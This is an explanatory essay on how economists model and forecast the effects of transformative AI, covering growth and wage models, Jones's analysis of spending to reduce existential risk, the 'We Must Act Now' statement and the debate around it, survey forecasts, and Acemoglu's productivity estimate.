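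In *Discussion*, the published comment on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) dispute its reassuring result about wages. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated, and moving from here to full automation might not help workers. Earlier automation tended to lower wages when it took over a worker's most expert tasks. Owners of AI might also gain enough political power that workers no longer receive what they contribute. This is a serious objection because most people want to know whether they would be better off than they are now.

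Thompson and colleagues raise two other doubts about the production model. Scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth even with AGI, and people's demands change as they get richer. They also doubt that computers could replace athletes, because spectators care about human struggle. They acknowledge that this last point has little effect on Restrepo's account of growth, because the economy can keep growing if machines do enough of the other tasks.

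They also question whether compute will keep growing. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. Those figures are old and leave out the graphics chips used for AI, which kept improving for longer. Better algorithms can also make up for slower hardware. From 2014 to 2023, better algorithms helped language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a 45-fold gain.

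### How much to spend on safety

Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will be developed, whereas "The A.I. Dilemma" was about whether to develop it at all. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If spending could remove the risk entirely, it would therefore be worth spending roughly 5% of GDP a year for two decades. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

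Jones's full model is less optimistic about how much spending can reduce the risk. Its baseline has a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, of which spending can remove at most half. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. An average person's remaining life is valued at 180 years of consumption, with no weight given to future generations. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. Across simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, the best level of spending averages above 8% of GDP. In some simulations it is zero, mainly because the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

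The arithmetic in the March 2025 draft seems inconsistent, though. Jones calculates that removing all the removable risk would be worth about 0.6 of a year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would total 1.58 years' GDP, which is more than the whole benefit. The cause seems to be that the formula measures the benefit in years of GDP but the spending as a share of ten years' GDP.

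With both in the same units, the baseline assumptions imply no spending. It would take an extinction risk of 10% over the decade to justify spending 15.8%, and a risk of 5% to justify 8.3%. Those risks are not outlandish, since the median estimate in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though these estimates were not specifically for the next ten years. Large spending could therefore still be justified, but only if the risk is much higher than the baseline or the spending is much more effective. Jones offers no data on effectiveness and tries almost the whole possible range. The introduction to the volume repeats the baseline figure of about 16%.

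### Taxes, information and power

Most governments rely heavily on taxing wages, which would be difficult in Restrepo's economy. In Agrawal and colleagues' summary, Korinek and Lockwood propose that governments first shift from taxing labour to taxing consumption, and later tax autonomous AI systems directly. In their formula, the best tax rate on AI depends on how patient people are, not on how productive AI is.

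Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet study how AI could affect the supply and quality of information. If AI passes on everything anyone discovers, people earn less from discovering it and may stop. A newspaper that loses its readers to AI summaries, for example, has less money for reporters. AI could then process information better but have less new information to process, and misinformation would be cheaper to make and harder to detect.

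Other chapters are about who would hold power. Athey and Morton find that a country that imports AI from a monopolist can be hurt by both job losses and the supplier's high prices. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig revisit Friedrich Hayek's argument that markets beat central planning because knowledge is scattered among many people. If AI can collect and use that knowledge, central decisions may become more efficient, which would make it very important who controls the AI.

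### What stayed the same

Many of the economists were the same. Both Joneses, Korinek, Stiglitz and Restrepo, for example, had all written for the 2019 volume.

The workshop economists also mostly used standard tools, and mainly changed what they let AI do in their models. Restrepo divides the economy into tasks and assumes everyone is paid the value of what they add, as in many models of earlier automation. Charles Jones applies the value of life that regulators use for road safety and pollution. Benjamin Jones's bottlenecks work much like the cost disease in the 2019 chapter he wrote with Aghion and Charles Jones.

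The range of subjects grew. Six of the nine challenges in the agenda by Brynjolfsson and colleagues go beyond growth, innovation and the distribution of income, and the Transformative AI volume has chapters on several of them, including safety, information and decision-making power. But some chapters are about the present. Manning and Aguirre measured how well today's American workers could cope with losing their jobs to AI. Many of the workers most exposed to AI are also well placed to adapt, but 7.2 million, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are highly exposed and poorly placed to find other work.

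## How have mainstream economists responded?

Many prominent economists have now said publicly that transformative AI deserves study, though this does not necessarily mean they expect it to arrive. In surveys, the typical economist expects growth to stay near its recent rate, and to be only moderately faster even if AI surpasses people at most tasks.

### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026 the three organisers of the Stanford workshop and Tom Cunningham, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, published a short statement called "We Must Act Now". It makes three claims:

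- AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years.
- This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The risks include large-scale job losses, and the benefits include much higher living standards.
- Economists, governments and the heads of technology companies need to start studying these effects now, and to create rules and institutions that push AI towards complementing people.

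The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, *We Must Act Now* (2026), reported more than 200 signers, including 16 Nobel laureates. Two days later the total was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signers ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen on the right. The list can't show what share of the profession agrees, because nobody counted those who declined to sign.

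The first two claims are only about what may happen, so an economist who gave such a transformation a 5% chance could sign. The third is that governments should act, a recommendation that NBER rules would not have allowed in the Transformative AI volume.

Some signers also had a professional stake in the subject. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and Korinek, one of the organisers, was on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic.

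The organisers stressed how little they knew. "We are driving in the fog," Cunningham said in the Stanford release. The Fortune article *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) mistakenly attributes the remark to Korinek.

Economists who signed disagreed about AI's likely effects. Hemmadi (2026), in *Prominent economists and tech leaders say AI's impact must be studied*, contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who predicts that AI won't raise productivity much or soon, with Charles Jones, who thinks it could greatly accelerate growth.

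Acemoglu signed mainly because of the last claim. He has argued for more than a decade that society should redirect technology towards helping workers, and he regards the pursuit of AGI as a plan to displace them. He also said he could not have signed the first draft and had helped revise it.

### Objections to the statement

John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that the statement called for policymakers to act before they had any idea what they were doing. Cochrane was glad nobody had steered the development of the steam engine, and thought the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it.

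The economics blogger Noah Smith refused to sign the statement. In Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, he complained that the statement recommended no particular policy, so signers might later be associated with proposals they had never seen.

Smith also thinks steering AI is nearly impossible, because inventors can't tell in advance whether a technology will replace workers or help them. Smith's examples include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists, which Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb had used as a test case. Hiring and pay in radiology rose instead of collapsing.

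This is a strong argument against a committee that chooses which inventions to encourage, but a weaker one against broader measures. For example, a government could tax machines and labour more equally without predicting what any invention will do.

Mordecai Kurz of Stanford signed the statement but told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that it was too weak because it gave governments no principle to follow. Kurz would have asked for AI designed to augment workers rather than replace them.

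Martha Gimbel of the Budget Lab at Yale thought the public debate had focused too much on what the technology can do. Hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have digitised them, and few firms made much use of videoconferencing until the pandemic. This objection applies more directly to the Stanford approach than the policy arguments of Cochrane, Smith and Kurz do, because an economist who starts from the existence of superhuman AI may overlook how slowly organisations adopt it.

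### What changed economists' minds

Gimbel's comments appear in *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (Oman Observer, 2026), a reprint of a New York Times article from that April. According to the article, most economists still saw little evidence that AI was disrupting the job market but had begun to take the possibility seriously.

The economists quoted there said they changed their minds because AI had improved. Alex Imas of the University of Chicago was fairly sceptical when ChatGPT came out in 2022, but changed his mind in late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that could reason through a problem step by step. Others changed theirs in early 2026, after trying coding tools and AI agents. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution realised that these tools could do the basic research she used to hire students to do.

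None of them mentioned the Stanford workshop, and Imas's change of mind came before it. The workshop may have influenced some economists, but the reason they gave was better software. Korinek said many colleagues still avoided the more extreme scenarios, such as AI that is better than people at every task. He called this "emotionally understandable but practically a really bad idea".

### What economists expect

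Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. From October 2025 to February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and 401 members of the public. Respondents took about eight hours on average to answer the questions.

Participants judged which of three scenarios would best describe AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost any freelance software job that would take an experienced person five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, research that once took years takes months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not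 anyone uses it for those tasks.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. They then forecast the American economy, first in general and then under each scenario. The table gives the median answers.

| Group | Yearly growth, 2045–49, overall forecast | Yearly growth, 2045–49, after rapid progress | Labour force participation in 2050 after rapid progress |
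|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

People sometimes quote the rapid-progress result as 3.5%, which is the median economist's forecast, and sometimes as about 4%, which is the abstract's figure for "experts" in general. Karger and colleagues also published the paper as an NBER working paper.

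Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was about 62% at the time. According to the researchers, AI would account for roughly half of the fall to 55%, or about 10 million jobs. Most of the rest would come from other causes, such as an ageing population.

These changes would be large, but much smaller than those in most definitions of transformative AI. If AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects total factor productivity to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, about 2.6 times the recent rate. The Stanford organisers' threshold for transformative AI was 3 to 5 times the historical average. No group's median forecast was close to 30% annual growth.

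Economists' main reason was that firms are slow to adopt new technology, as they were with electricity and personal computers. Others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the group that helped run the survey, adds that people with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs.

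Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists the researchers had invited. The participants were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, though adjusting for experience and location made little difference to the results. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled forecasts closer to past values.

The medians also don't show how uncertain the economists were. Assuming rapid AI progress, the typical economist saw a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s would be below 1% and a 10% chance that it would be above 7%.

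### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

In 2025 Cunningham argued that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variance in forecasts by source. In economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030, more than four-fifths of the variance came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth under a given scenario accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for only 0.3%.

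A rough calculation shows why the last figure is so small. The economist at the 25th percentile gave rapid progress a 6.7% chance, and the one at the 75th gave it 20%. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, this difference changes expected growth by only 0.13 points. By contrast, the 25th and 75th percentile forecasts of growth after rapid progress differed by 1.6 points.

The result therefore depends partly on economists' belief that even rapid progress would have modest effects. If they all thought it would add 20 percentage points to growth, the same disagreement about its likelihood would change expected growth by 2.7 points. The surveyed economists disagree about the future of AI, but their disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts.

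Karger and colleagues also note that two people might imagine different technology under the same label. Someone who takes "rapid progress" to mean excellent software but mediocre robots, for instance, might expect less growth than someone who imagines both at their best. Some apparent disagreement about economics could therefore be disagreement about AI.

Even so, the finding supports the Stanford organisers' choice of question. If economists disagree so much about the effects of a given level of AI, it makes sense to assume that level and study its effects.

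### Newer polls

The survey closed in February 2026, so its responses don't reflect the AI advances later that year. A separate panel, surveyed that February, thought rapid progress was more likely, but its economic forecasts were much the same. Later polls used different questions, so they can't show directly whether economists have changed their growth forecasts.

In May 2026 the Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked its panel of American economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. Almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10% agreed, with answers weighted by confidence (Chicago Booth Review, *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market*, 2026). But more than half thought AI would reduce the earning potential of substantial numbers of highly skilled workers.

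The Wall Street Journal surveyed 16 leading economists for a feature published on 9 June, *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI*, which Harvard's Kennedy School lists as Furman (2026). Half expected no net change in the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to the newsletter Platformer's summary in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The sample is so small that one or two different answers could change the overall result.

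In July Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, surveyed 120 economists and labour market experts, though not all of them answered the questions about AI. Nearly all who did expected AI to raise productivity within three years. But 70% expected only a modest-to-moderate boost, and 4% expected a transformative one. Because the forecast covered only three years, someone who expects great changes by 2040 could still have given the modest answer.

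### Acemoglu's estimate and the replies

Acemoglu's 2024 paper "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" is the best-known case for small gains. In Karger and colleagues' summary, it estimates that realistic near-term adoption adds only about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. The estimate is low mainly because most tasks exposed to AI either have little value or are still too hard to automate reliably.

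The method adds up savings task by task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI does 5% of the economy's tasks, measured by value, and makes them 15% cheaper. Average costs then fall by 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75%, which is less than 0.1 percentage points a year when spread over ten years.

Economists using similar methods can get much larger estimates by changing the inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated gains of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, depending on how widely firms adopt AI and how many tasks they can profitably automate. In a hypothetical case where AI did half of all tasks and made them 20% cheaper, costs would fall by 10% over a decade, or about one percentage point a year.

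A deeper objection is that adding up savings on existing tasks leaves out the faster discovery of new ideas, which could cause the growth explosion that Aghion, Jones and Jones described. Phil Trammell and Korinek reviewed models of this kind in 2023. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

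But these economists are mostly describing different technologies. Acemoglu estimated what AI would probably do in the near future, while the growth models assume AI that can do nearly all work, including research. Karger and colleagues therefore think the two views are partly compatible. Acemoglu's estimate could be right for its period but have little bearing on the economy the Stanford contributors had to imagine.

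Other replies have been blunter. Brynjolfsson told Fortune he was puzzled by many of Acemoglu's projections. Smith accused Acemoglu of getting the low figure by arbitrarily assuming away parts of his own model, but gave no details in the post.

Acemoglu has become more worried since. In July 2026 he told Guggenheim that the acceleration in AI around the end of 2025 had surprised him, especially in coding and other simple cognitive tasks. He now thinks AI will definitely be able to do 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years, and that the disruption would be huge. He still thinks it is unrealistic that AI will do 40% or 50% of entry-level jobs within a couple of years, a prediction he attributed to Amodei.

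Acemoglu's quotation is about what AI will be able to do, though Guggenheim's newsletter presents it as a forecast that AI will displace 10% of jobs. The quotation doesn't imply large productivity gains either. If AI did 10% of tasks and made them 15% cheaper, as in the first example, productivity growth would rise by only about 0.15 percentage points a year. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see* reports that Acemoglu mainly fears for people's livelihoods if AI does to office work what robots did to factories, only faster.

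The evidence so far does not settle the argument. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper completed mostly in June, found small effects on productivity and small, mixed effects on jobs. Brynjolfsson and two co-authors had earlier found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall, but no strong link to whether a firm had adopted AI.

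Acemoglu's estimate would predict small effects in 2026, and so would the argument Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson made at the first Toronto conference, that the gains arrive only after firms have reorganised.
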